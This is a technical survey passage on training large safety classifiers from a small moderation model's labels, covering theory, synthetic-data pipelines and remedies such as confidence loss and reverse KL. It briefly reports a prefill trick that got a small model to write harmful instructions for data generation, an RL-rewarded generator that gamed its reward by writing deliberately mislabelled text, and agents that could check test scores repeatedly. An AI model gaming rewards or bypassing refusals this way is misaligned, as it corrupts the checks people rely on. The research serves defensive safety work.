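### Why more data does not always produce an imitator

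*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a puzzle. A Bayesian learner starts with a range of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that best predict the data. If the larger model's hypotheses include "do whatever the small model does", enough labels should lead it to favour that hypothesis and copy its teacher.

One possible reason is that none of the student's hypotheses matches the teacher's behaviour exactly. The post compares the student to someone who learns from a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences. This reader cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected book would teach. Even a student with more hypotheses than the teacher may lack one that matches it. For example, a small model might be undecided between "always heads" and "always tails", so flips sampled from it one at a time would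 look like those of a fair coin. A larger model could include both of these hypotheses but not the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

The post also raises the question of why a student that treats typos as random noise would not reproduce them at the same rate. For a classifier, one answer is the decision threshold. Suppose the student learns that the teacher flags a certain kind of violation 80% of the time. It then gives each such violation a score of 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all. The student therefore avoids the teacher's scattered mistakes even though it matches the teacher's probabilities exactly.

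Systematic mistakes need a different answer. EleutherAI suggests that the labels favour the teacher's flawed rule, while the student's prior, its belief before seeing the labels, favours the truth. An invented example shows how long such a prior can hold out. Suppose the student considers two hypotheses, each allowing for one random mistake in ten labels:

- The labels follow the policy.
- The labels follow the policy, except that euphemistic self-harm posts count as safe.

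Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. A euphemistic post labelled "safe" has probability 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second, so each one shifts the odds towards the second by a factor of nine. After four such posts, the first hypothesis is still slightly ahead, since 9⁴ is 6,561. After five, the second is ahead by almost six to one. If one post in a thousand is of this kind, the student sees five of them in about 5,000 labels. More data from the same teacher can therefore make a student worse on the posts that the teacher gets wrong.

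Neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners, and the Alignment Forum version of the post adds that its model probably understates the role of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. But Burns and colleagues also conclude that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

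Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for models that predict a number, such as a severity score, and measure error by the average squared difference:

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit}$$

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. Suppose two paraphrases both have a true severity of 0.8, and the teacher scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The student's features do not distinguish the paraphrases, so it must give both the same score, and 0.6 is the closest fit to the teacher's scores. The teacher's average squared error is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 and the misfit is 0.09, so the student's error is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04. If the teacher had scored both paraphrases 0.3, the student would have done the same, with no misfit, and would have been no more accurate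 than the teacher.

The geometric proof assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. Linear scoring functions on fixed features form such a set. The proof also assumes that the true function is in the set and that training finds the member closest to the teacher. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point inside brings you closer to everything in the set, so if the teacher is outside the set, the student is closer to the true function than the teacher is.

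For yes-or-no classifiers, subtracting the student's disagreement with the teacher from the teacher's error rate does not give a reliable upper limit on the student's error. That rule depends on averaging answers, and the average of "yes" and "no" is neither. In the earlier table, the teacher's error rate is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.114, so subtracting would give a limit of 0.086. The student's actual error rate is 0.134, because some of the disagreements are new mistakes.

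A second theorem allows for a student that can only approximate the truth and has limited data. One of its extra error terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. In experiments on molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, the student's gain over its teacher broadly tracked the misfit. But on two of the three molecular datasets, teacher error minus misfit was sometimes negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the extra terms were not negligible there.

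*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train classifiers. It also replaces the convexity assumption with averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. This brings the theory closer to safety classifiers, but the guarantee still applies to predicted probabilities rather than decisions at a threshold.

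Lang and colleagues work with classification directly. They give each text a set of neighbours, for example its fluent paraphrases, and make two assumptions. The student must usually give neighbours the same label, and wrongly labelled texts must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. To copy a mistake, the student would then also have to misjudge neighbours whose labels are right, which would increase its training error. The simplest version of their bound, for texts of one true class, is

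$$\text{student error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u$$

where $d$ is the student's disagreement with the weak labels, $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $c$ measures how well correct labels connect to wrong ones, and $u$ is the share of texts whose neighbours the student does not label consistently. With $d = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.20$, $c = 0.8$ and $u = 0.03$, the bound is 0.15 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.13, lower than the teacher's 0.20.

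In a test on film reviews, the teacher labeled each review only by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The measured connection was much weaker for the positive reviews, and the bound correctly guaranteed improvement only on the negative ones. A safety classifier could likewise improve on only one class, raising fewer false alarms than its teacher without improving recall.

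A student can fit every weak label, mistakes included, and still do better on new text, which is called *benign overfitting*. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) derives conditions for success and failure under one particular data distribution. It compares how much of the true signal survives training with how much contamination other features add. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition, which is that little of what the teacher misses falls within the student's main internal features. A student that matches its training labels has therefore not necessarily failed, although the falling accuracy in the experiments of Burns and colleagues shows that overfitting is often harmful.

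In the theory of Yao and colleagues, pretraining starts the student close enough to the truth that training on weak labels can bring it closer. The student's error falls at first, then levels off. Part of the remaining error grows with the square of the teacher's bias, and further training does not reduce that part. Halving the bias cuts it to a quarter. The proof uses idealised Gaussian data and replaces pretraining with a simple statistical procedure that finds the main direction of variation.

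*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses elicitation in two-layer networks. Pretraining narrows a concept's location to a small subspace of the student's inputs but does not determine its exact direction. Weak supervision finds the direction, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of the subspace rather than of the whole input. The student also keeps its other features. However, the guarantee requires a teacher that is already nearly right, and the teacher's own error limits the student's guaranteed precision. The analysis is therefore a better explanation of how weak labels elicit a feature than of how a student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

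*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025) also proves that elicitation is possible. But it finds that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, which a refinement-based method overcomes.

### Which assumptions fit a safety classifier

The assumption that pretraining already covers the concept is plausible for widely discussed harms such as threats or hate speech, but doubtful for a platform's own exceptions. The convexity assumption holds if the developer trains only a linear layer on frozen features, but not in ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. This may not matter much in practice, because Charikar and colleagues found the same relation between gain and misfit in three synthetic tests without convexity.

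The bound from Lang and colleagues requires the teacher to be wrong on less than half of each class. A guard model can fail this condition even when its overall accuracy is high. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are violating and the teacher's threshold is set to keep false positives very low. If it catches 40 violations and wrongly flags 9 permitted posts, its accuracy is 93.1%, but it mislabels 60% of the violating posts. A threshold that suits a live filter can therefore produce poor training labels.

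All of these theorems also assume that the test data resemble the training data, but live traffic changes. People trying to evade a filter also look for wordings it classifies inconsistently, so the assumption about neighbours is least likely to hold where attackers are active.

Developers can test that assumption on a suspected blind spot. For example, they could rewrite a sample of the euphemistic self-harm posts in plain words and compare the base model's scores for the two versions. If the scores are close, the student may learn from correct labels on plainly worded posts to flag the euphemistic ones. If the scores are far apart, the teacher's "safe" labels are the main evidence the student gets about the euphemistic posts, and it will probably learn to label them safe too.

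## Making training data with a small moderation model

A small moderation model can label existing posts, write new ones, or pick out the posts most worth training on. Each use introduces its own errors. Developers also have to decide how much harmful and harmless text to include, and whether to keep the small model's scores or only its yes-or-no labels.

None of these six published pipelines for guard models uses a small moderation model to both write and label the text for a larger student. The closest is Roblox Guard 1.0, described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), in which small models write most of the new text but larger ones label it. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) reverses the sizes, training a small student on a large guard's labels. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic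 Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trains a generator to write examples that are hard for a small classifier. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) checks labels through a debate between copies of one model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates its data from a long written policy, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* turns disagreements between models into a third label.

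| Pipeline | Writer of the new text | Source of the labels | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandwana and colleagues | Models of 3B to 7B | Mistral Small (24B) and the larger DeepSeek-R1; public datasets | 8B |
| Lee and colleagues | 2B for prompts, 7B and 8B for replies | Llama Guard 3 (8B); a public dataset | 435M |
| Ilin and colleagues | 7B and a larger Mixtral model | Public datasets; for new text, the label requested from the generator | 300M |
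| Mazza and Levi | GPT-5-mini (size undisclosed) | The label requested, if two GPT-5-mini judges agree | GPT-4.1-nano (undisclosed); Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Unnamed for English | The written policy, with a judge model checking | 0.8B and 4B |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Several Qwen models | Votes of 72B and 235B models, corrected with a 32B model | 0.6B, 4B and 8B |

### Labelling collected text

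Suppose a platform has 100,000 unlabelled posts, 2% of them harmful, and a teacher with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The teacher flags 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful posts and 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones. Its labels are 94.7% accurate overall, but about three quarters of its 6,500 "harmful" labels are wrong. The 93,500 posts it labels safe include the other 400 harmful ones.

The developer could keep only the flagged posts that the teacher is confident about. Suppose 60% of the correct flags score above 0.9, but only 10% of the false alarms do. That leaves 960 harmful and 490 harmless posts, so about two thirds of the labels are right. The filter also discards 640 harmful posts that the teacher was less sure of, and many of those will be the borderline cases a student most needs. It cannot remove mistakes the teacher is confident about, so it will not help if the teacher is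 always confident that a reclaimed slur is hate speech.

People can catch some of these mistakes. At the labelling rate that Liu and colleagues report from Meta, 500 posts would take expert reviewers a week or two. If the reviewers read 500 of the 1,450 remaining posts at random, they will find about 169 harmless ones and can relabel them as safe:

| Posts labelled "harmful" | Harmful | Harmless | Correct labels |
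|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged posts | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 960 | 490 | 66% |
| Scores above 0.9, 500 posts audited | 960 | 321 | 75% |
| Scores above 0.9, all 1,450 audited | 960 | 0 | 100% |

Without the confidence filter, the same 500 reviews would raise the share of correct labels only from 25% to 26%. The relabelled posts are also worth keeping because they are harmless texts that the teacher mislabelled with high confidence.

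Auditing the posts labelled safe is much harder. A random sample of 500 contains about two harmful posts on average, and roughly one sample in eight contains none. Reviewers will find more if they read the safe-labelled posts with the highest scores, but they will only catch those the teacher almost labelled harmful. A harmful post that the teacher scores at 0.01 will almost certainly stay in the training set as an example of safe text.

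### Writing new text

When a platform has only a few examples of a rare harm, a small language model can write thousands more. But it may refuse, keep to obvious topics, reuse a few sentence patterns, or write something that doesn't match the label it was given.

When Lee and colleagues asked a 2-billion-parameter model for a harmful instruction, it complied only 13% of the time. Writing the opening words of its answer for it raised the rate to 97%. They collected 100,000 instructions this way and had other models answer each one twice, once with a refusal and once harmfully. Llama Guard 3 then labelled each instruction on its own and with each reply.

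Adding this material to a public dataset raised the number of topic clusters in the prompts from 65 to 332. The student's average F1 over four benchmarks rose only from 0.727 to 0.736, but its average AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall) rose from 0.796 to 0.836. The gains shrank as the synthetic set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 instructions, which the experimenters attributed to redundancy.

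The 2-billion-parameter writer also produced the best AUPRC. Five other writers, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, produced scores between 0.812 and 0.822. The writers came from different model families, so size may not explain the difference, and one of the 7-billion-parameter writers did slightly better on F1. Still, the result suggests that a writer doesn't have to be large when a better model does the labelling.

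Roblox's rules cover things like soliciting donations and directing users off the platform, which are largely absent from public safety datasets. Nandwana and colleagues therefore gave a 7-billion-parameter model the policy text and had it write prompts meant to get around each rule. Three other small models answered the prompts, and the larger judges labeled whether each exchange broke the rules. These synthetic exchanges make up 173,831 of the 384,233 training examples, or 45%.

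Training without them had very uneven effects on F1:

| Test | All data | Without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own benchmark | 79.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation test | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| WildGuard replies | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| BeaverTails | 87.3% | 85.3% |

Removing the synthetic data lowers the score by only two points on BeaverTails, whose training examples stayed in the data, but by far more on Roblox's benchmark. This is consistent with the small models that wrote the data mainly supplying missing topics. But the ablation removed the text and its labels together, and nearly halved the training set, so it doesn't test how the student would have done if a small guard model had labelled the same exchanges.

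#### Writing from a detailed policy

A model asked for "hate speech" or "violence" tends to produce the same few typical cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* counters this with a constitution, a set of 46 policy files divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that also appear in legitimate text and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.

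The generator then imitates the style of a real prompt to write two new ones, a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. A judge model checks each text against the policy and rewrites any that have drifted from it. The Qwen team also writes pairs, but its example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches a classifier not to react to "how to make". With the HaloGuard pairs, a classifier can't use the dangerous noun to tell the two prompts apart either.

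The 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks, and the best competitor in its comparison averages 87.0. That comparison uses Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0 on the same benchmarks, though it uses the better mode for each benchmark, which inflates the average. HaloGuard also has no ablation that removes the twins or the fine subcategories, so it is unclear how much either contributed to its scores.

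#### Checking the label by debate

A generator that writes borderline cases often produces ones that don't match the intended label. Mazza and Levi start with a policy and a few unlabelled examples. The generator, GPT-5-mini, lists ways in which cases can differ and possible values for each, then writes a borderline case for a randomly chosen value and label. Another copy, the advocate, always argues for the intended label. Two judges assess the case independently and can revise their verdicts in a second round, after reading the other arguments. The case enters the training set only if both judges agree with the label. Otherwise the generator rewrites it to address their objections, and discards it if repeated attempts fail.

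One rule applies when a user sends the same message three times. The generator tried to write a conversation that came close to triggering this rule without doing so, but it included three differently worded questions about how the number of selections in a combined bet affects the payout. A judge objected that these were the same question. In the rewritten version, the user asks about the payout twice and then asks about cashing out early.

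The student's accuracy on human-labelled examples was 0.85 with the debate, 0.58 without any check on the labels, and 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own work. Mazza and Levi suspect that the single model mostly confirmed its first judgement.

GPT-4.1-nano, trained on 1,000 synthetic examples per task from GPT-5-mini, averaged about 0.91 on the four human-labelled tests, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5-mini itself when prompted with the policy. Nearly all of the lead came from one task, detecting health advice, where GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.89 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.73. On the other three tasks, the two models scored within 0.02 of each other, on tests of only 112 to 164 examples.

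Debate works best when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose the generator's label is wrong 40% of the time and each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If the judges err independently, both accept a wrong label in 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6% of cases and a correct one in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4%, so 4% of the accepted labels are wrong. If the judges always make the same mistakes, those figures rise to 8% and 48%, and 14% of the accepted labels are wrong. Two copies of the same small guard model would probably be closer to the second case.

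### Choosing which items to keep

A model that labels badly may still be good at finding posts for people to label. In the example with 100,000 posts, a random 500 would contain about 10 harmful ones. A random 500 of the flagged posts would contain about 123, and 500 of those scoring above 0.9 would contain about 331. If reviewers label the chosen posts, the student trains on none of the teacher's wrong labels, and its training data contains 12 or 33 times as many violations as a random sample would for the same money. The developer should still spend part of the budget on random posts, because the flagged ones include none of the 400 violations that the teacher misses. Because the student learns from trusted labels, its success would not be weak-to-strong generalisation in the strict sense.

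A small model can also indicate which labelled examples are difficult. Ilin and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on public safety data and computed its loss on every training example. The loss is high when the classifier gives the recorded label a low probability.
2. They dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss, on the grounds that many of those were probably mislabelled or anomalous. From the rest they kept the examples with above-average loss, which they call "hard but learnable".
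3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on the examples they had kept, and had it write 10,000 new ones.
4. They trained the small classifier further on the new text.

In a variant, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator whenever the classifier's loss was high. The results on ToxicChat, a test built from real chatbot conversations, were mixed:

| Training data | F1 | AUPRC |
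|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Plus text from the fine-tuned generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Plus text from the rewarded generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After a second round of rewards | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The fine-tuned generator's text made the classifier better at ranking posts but worse at the fixed threshold, though a new threshold might have recovered the loss. On three other benchmarks, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points. Adding the rewards only made the results worse. Ilin and colleagues read the output and found that the generator had begun to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. These mislabelled examples earned high rewards because they were very hard to predict.

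Another filter in the same work did much better. The researchers generated a million variations on public prompts, and a classifier trained with them scored an F1 of 0.55 on ToxicChat. They then used the 435-million-parameter HarmAug classifier to turn each text into a vector and kept only the synthetic texts that closely resembled real validation examples. Training with this much smaller dataset raised F1 to 0.77. The validation examples also came from ToxicChat, so some of the gain probably reflects a better match to that test.

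Selecting examples by the small model's loss can miss labeling mistakes when the same model supplied the labels, because the model usually gives its own labels a high probability. The labels and the loss should come from different models, or at least from models trained on different data.

Researchers outside safety also use small models to choose training data for larger ones, which they call "superfiltering". *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) found that examples that are hard for one model tend to be hard for models of other sizes, from 1 to 13 billion parameters. This is the main reason to expect the method to work, though the study also found many noisy examples among those it selected. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), smaller models chose pretraining text for a 760-million-parameter model, which performed much better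 than it did with random text. The benefit began to fall only when training the small model took a quarter of the larger one's compute.

*Follow the Features* (2026) tests a more extreme case, using a filter with 270 million parameters in place of one with 12 billion. The smaller filter had no instruction training, but training on data chosen with it still led to higher scores on a test of instruction following than training on a random selection. The scores were 2.55 to 1.92 under one training schedule and 2.24 to 1.45 under another. On a broader set of benchmarks, the filtered data did better under the first schedule and equally well under the second. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), a model that chose its own training data did about as well as one trained on a larger model's choices. None of these four studies trained a safety classifier,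 and a moderation filter may also consistently pass over harms it doesn't recognise.

### Balancing harmful and harmless text

Developers usually train on a much larger share of harmful text than live traffic contains, because a student trained on data with only 2% violations can score well by flagging almost nothing. But if they use the teacher's labels to balance the classes, harmless text that the teacher wrongly flagged also becomes a larger share of the training data.

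Suppose the developer keeps all 6,500 flagged posts from the earlier example and adds 6,500 at random from those labelled safe. About 28 of the added posts are harmful and 6,472 are harmless. The training set now has 11,372 harmless posts, of which 4,900, or 43%, are labelled "harmful", compared with 5% in the original 100,000 posts. Scattered mistakes average out only while they are a minority, and 43% is close to half. If the developer applies the confidence filter first and then balances 1,450 posts against 1,450, about 25% of the harmless posts are mislabelled.

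The mix also determines how strict the classifier becomes. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model more permissive about borderline texts, and used this effect to build the "controversial" label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, train one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones.
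3. Have both models label the half that they did not train on.
4. Mark the texts on which they disagree as controversial.

The technical report calls the model with extra safe examples "strict", which contradicts its finding that such examples make a model more permissive. The names don't affect the method, which uses only the disagreement between the models.

A small guard could contribute a lot here, because the procedure needs two models that differ in strictness rather than one very accurate model. Their disagreements show where the policy is unclear, but not where both models are wrong. On some benchmarks, scores depend heavily on whether these controversial texts count as safe or unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat if they count as unsafe and 82.8 if they count as safe. On Aegis, another prompt benchmark, its F1 is higher if they count as unsafe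 (91.4) than if they count as safe (76.0).

A training set can have equal numbers of violations and non-violations overall but be unbalanced within each source. In the Roblox training set, 77% of the exchanges answered by one Qwen model are violations, compared with 22% of the WildGuard exchanges. A student model could get many labels right just by recognising where the reply came from.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an early version of its training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. When the developers added translated safe text without a limit, it grew to 65.6% of the pool and recall on English prompts fell. They now translate both members of each pair and cap how much each language contributes.

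The released 0.8-billion-parameter model wrongly flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, against 22.1% in English on the same evaluation. The quality of the translations, or of the harmless examples near the boundary between safe and harmful, seems a likelier cause than the developers' explanation, which is a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. Harmful text makes up 28.7% of their Indic data but only 25.4% of their Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, for which the false-positive rate is 22.5%. A shortage of harmful examples should also make a classifier flag fewer prompts.

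### Soft scores or hard labels

Keeping the teacher's scores lets the developer give close calls less weight in training. In the example with 100,000 posts, suppose correct flags score 0.85 on average and false alarms 0.65. Weighting each flagged post by its score then raises harmful posts' share of the total weight from 25% to 30%, a much smaller improvement than the confidence filter gave. A false alarm with a score of 0.65 also still trains the student to rate the post as more likely harmful than not.

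Scores can mislead if the teacher is badly calibrated, for example if far fewer than 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Lee and colleagues compared hard labels with scores smoothed to various degrees, and hard labels gave the best AUPRC. A small teacher might give a different result, because their teacher was an 8-billion-parameter guard model and their student also learned from the public dataset's own labels.

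Storing the raw scores takes up almost no space, and it lets a developer later convert them into hard labels at any threshold, including one that differs from the threshold used on live traffic, or drop the uncertain posts. To do either of these with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels saved, the developer would have to run the teacher over all 100,000 posts again.

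## Training the larger model without copying the teacher's mistakes

In the plain recipe, the larger model trains on the small model's labels exactly as if a person had supplied them. Burns and colleagues gave the student a new output layer with one score per answer. On their language tasks they trained it for two epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 32 texts. The labels were the teacher's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no decisions. If the teacher gives a text the score $w$ and the student gives it $s$, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

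$$L = -w\log s - (1-w)\log(1-s)$$

For each text, this loss is lowest when $s = w$, whether or not the teacher's label is right. A student that minimised it perfectly would therefore copy the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

Many teams train only a small part of the larger model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 8, the setting EleutherAI used, has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. LoRA saves memory, but it does not seem to stop the larger model from copying the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried it at several ranks to prevent this and found no improvement.

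A model that follows instructions can also keep its normal output when trained as a classifier. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0, and computed the loss on that token alone. The result depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the best rate differed between datasets.

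After this narrow training to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a model also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, although the prompt covered only cyberattacks. It also still output "yes" for cyberattack requests when the question in the prompt was whether the user was French. Training on ordinary instructions afterwards largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Shuffling the two kinds of data together worked less well, because a classification example contributes one token to the loss, compared with about 4,000 for an instruction example.

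### When to stop

As described earlier, a student can overfit to its teacher's systematic mistakes within the first epoch. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result in its statistical framework, that training on weak labels does not converge to the true function no matter how much data there is.

One safeguard is to hold back some weakly labelled texts and stop training when the student predicts their labels best. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, this raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for stopping at the best moment according to the true labels. On the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, stopping according to the true labels raised PGR by about 5 points.

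The held-back labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels, so a student that copies those mistakes scores higher on them. The student in the earlier example is 86.6% accurate and agrees with its teacher on 88.6% of posts. If another epoch raised agreement to 93% and lowered accuracy to 83%, the student would score higher on a weakly labelled validation set.

The earlier version would usually score higher than the later one on a few hundred posts with trusted labels. If the two versions disagree on 8% of posts, the earlier one will get about 18 more right out of 500, give or take 6. The 500 posts used to choose between them can't also serve as the final test.

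### Letting the student overrule a label

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was a *confidence loss*, which mixes the weak label with the student's own current decision. The training target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is 1 if the student's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

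Suppose the teacher gives a violating post a score of 0.1, the student gives it 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The target is 0.1 at the start of training, 0.55 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and 0.775 when it reaches 0.75. Once $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, the target cannot be on the opposite side of the threshold from the student's score, however extreme the teacher's score is. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, and later training reinforces any wrong decisions the student still makes.

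With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting. When the student was much larger than its teacher, stopping training at the best point, rather than the point chosen using weak labels, added about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. But for smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

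The threshold needs changing for moderation. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. In a batch of 32 posts with three violations, that rule would mark 16 posts as violations, at least 13 of them harmless. For unbalanced data, they recommend taking the share from the teacher's predictions. But the teacher in the earlier example flagged 6.5% of posts when only 2% were violations, so this method would train the student to flag too many posts as well. A small sample with trusted labels gives a better estimate of the violation rate.

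### Reversing the loss

Another remedy changes how the loss measures the distance between the student's scores and the teacher's. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on the order in which one compares them. Minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the forward version. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, propose the reverse version:

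$$s\log\frac{s}{w} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-w}$$

For a single text, both versions are lowest when the student matches the teacher. They differ when the student has to give the same score to several texts with different labels. Forward KL then leads to the average of the labels. Reverse KL leads to the average of their log-odds, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, which gives confident labels more weight. Here are the resulting scores for three paraphrases of the same violation:

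| Weak labels | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 0.03, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the student trained with reverse KL catches the violation in the first row and misses it in the second. Reverse KL helps if the teacher is usually right when it is confident, but hurts if the teacher is confidently wrong, as a guard model may be when it misreads a slur or euphemism.

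Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to predict which of two replies was less harmful or more helpful. Reverse KL did better than forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. With larger Qwen2.5 models, the gains were too small to mean much. A 14-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 96.5% with reverse KL, 96.4% with forward KL and 96.1% with cross-entropy. Forward KL and cross-entropy are equivalent as training objectives, so the 0.3-point gap between them gives an idea of how much such results vary by chance.

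The method did better when the experimenters flipped labels at random. With 30% of the labels flipped, a GPT-2 medium student scored 90.0% with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With 50% flipped, reverse KL did worse, scoring 45.4% while forward KL scored 54.0%. Each score comes from a single run. Random flips are also much easier to overcome than systematic mistakes, and Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

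### Several teachers, or several steps

A developer with several small models can average their scores to make the labels. Jeon and colleagues go further in a method called RAVEN, which learns how much weight each teacher deserves. The target for a text is

$$\sum_i \theta_i w_i, \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

where $w_i$ is the score from teacher $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The method has three steps:

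1. Train several teachers from different random starting points.
2. Train the student only on texts that all the teachers label the same way, with equal weights.
3. Train on all the texts, updating the student and the weights in turn.

The second step prevents a shortcut. The loss is a weighted average of the student's losses against each teacher, so the easiest way to reduce it is to give more weight to whichever teacher the student already resembles. Before the student has learned anything, that choice of teacher would be nearly arbitrary.

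Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on data that differed from the teachers' training data. It outperformed the best alternative method by 55% in image classification and 57% in text classification. In most cases, RAVEN gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight without using true labels to identify it.

When teachers make the same mistake on a text, voting cannot correct it. RAVEN treats such a text as an easy example, so the text enters the second step with the wrong label. Guard models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they also disagree because they enforce different policies.

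A developer can use models of intermediate size instead of adding teachers. The small model labels text for a slightly larger one, which labels new text for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. When students were trained directly on the small model's labels, larger students recovered less of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. The intermediate steps removed much of that problem. They helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies. Intermediate steps therefore seem worth the extra training only when a medium-sized student improves on the teacher and a large one does not.

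### Filtering and relabelling

A weak label is more likely to be wrong when the student disagrees with it. In the earlier table of 1,000 posts, the two models disagreed on 114, and the teacher was wrong about 90 of them. Dropping all 114 would raise label accuracy from 80% to 87.6%. Replacing their labels with the student's answers would keep every post and raise accuracy to 86.6%. Neither method removes the 110 mistakes that the student has already copied.

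A simpler method is to train only on the examples the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

The AI agents that Wen and colleagues assigned to the problem found more elaborate filters. One kept the half of the training texts whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representation, for example because similar texts had the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-tuned method. The agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, which probably inflated this result.

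Another of the agents' methods estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of text and then corrects the labels with Bayes' rule. Suppose the base model gives a post a 70% chance of violating the policy, and the teacher calls it safe. Assume that the teacher wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts of this kind. If it catches 90% of the violations, the chance that this post is one falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.20$$

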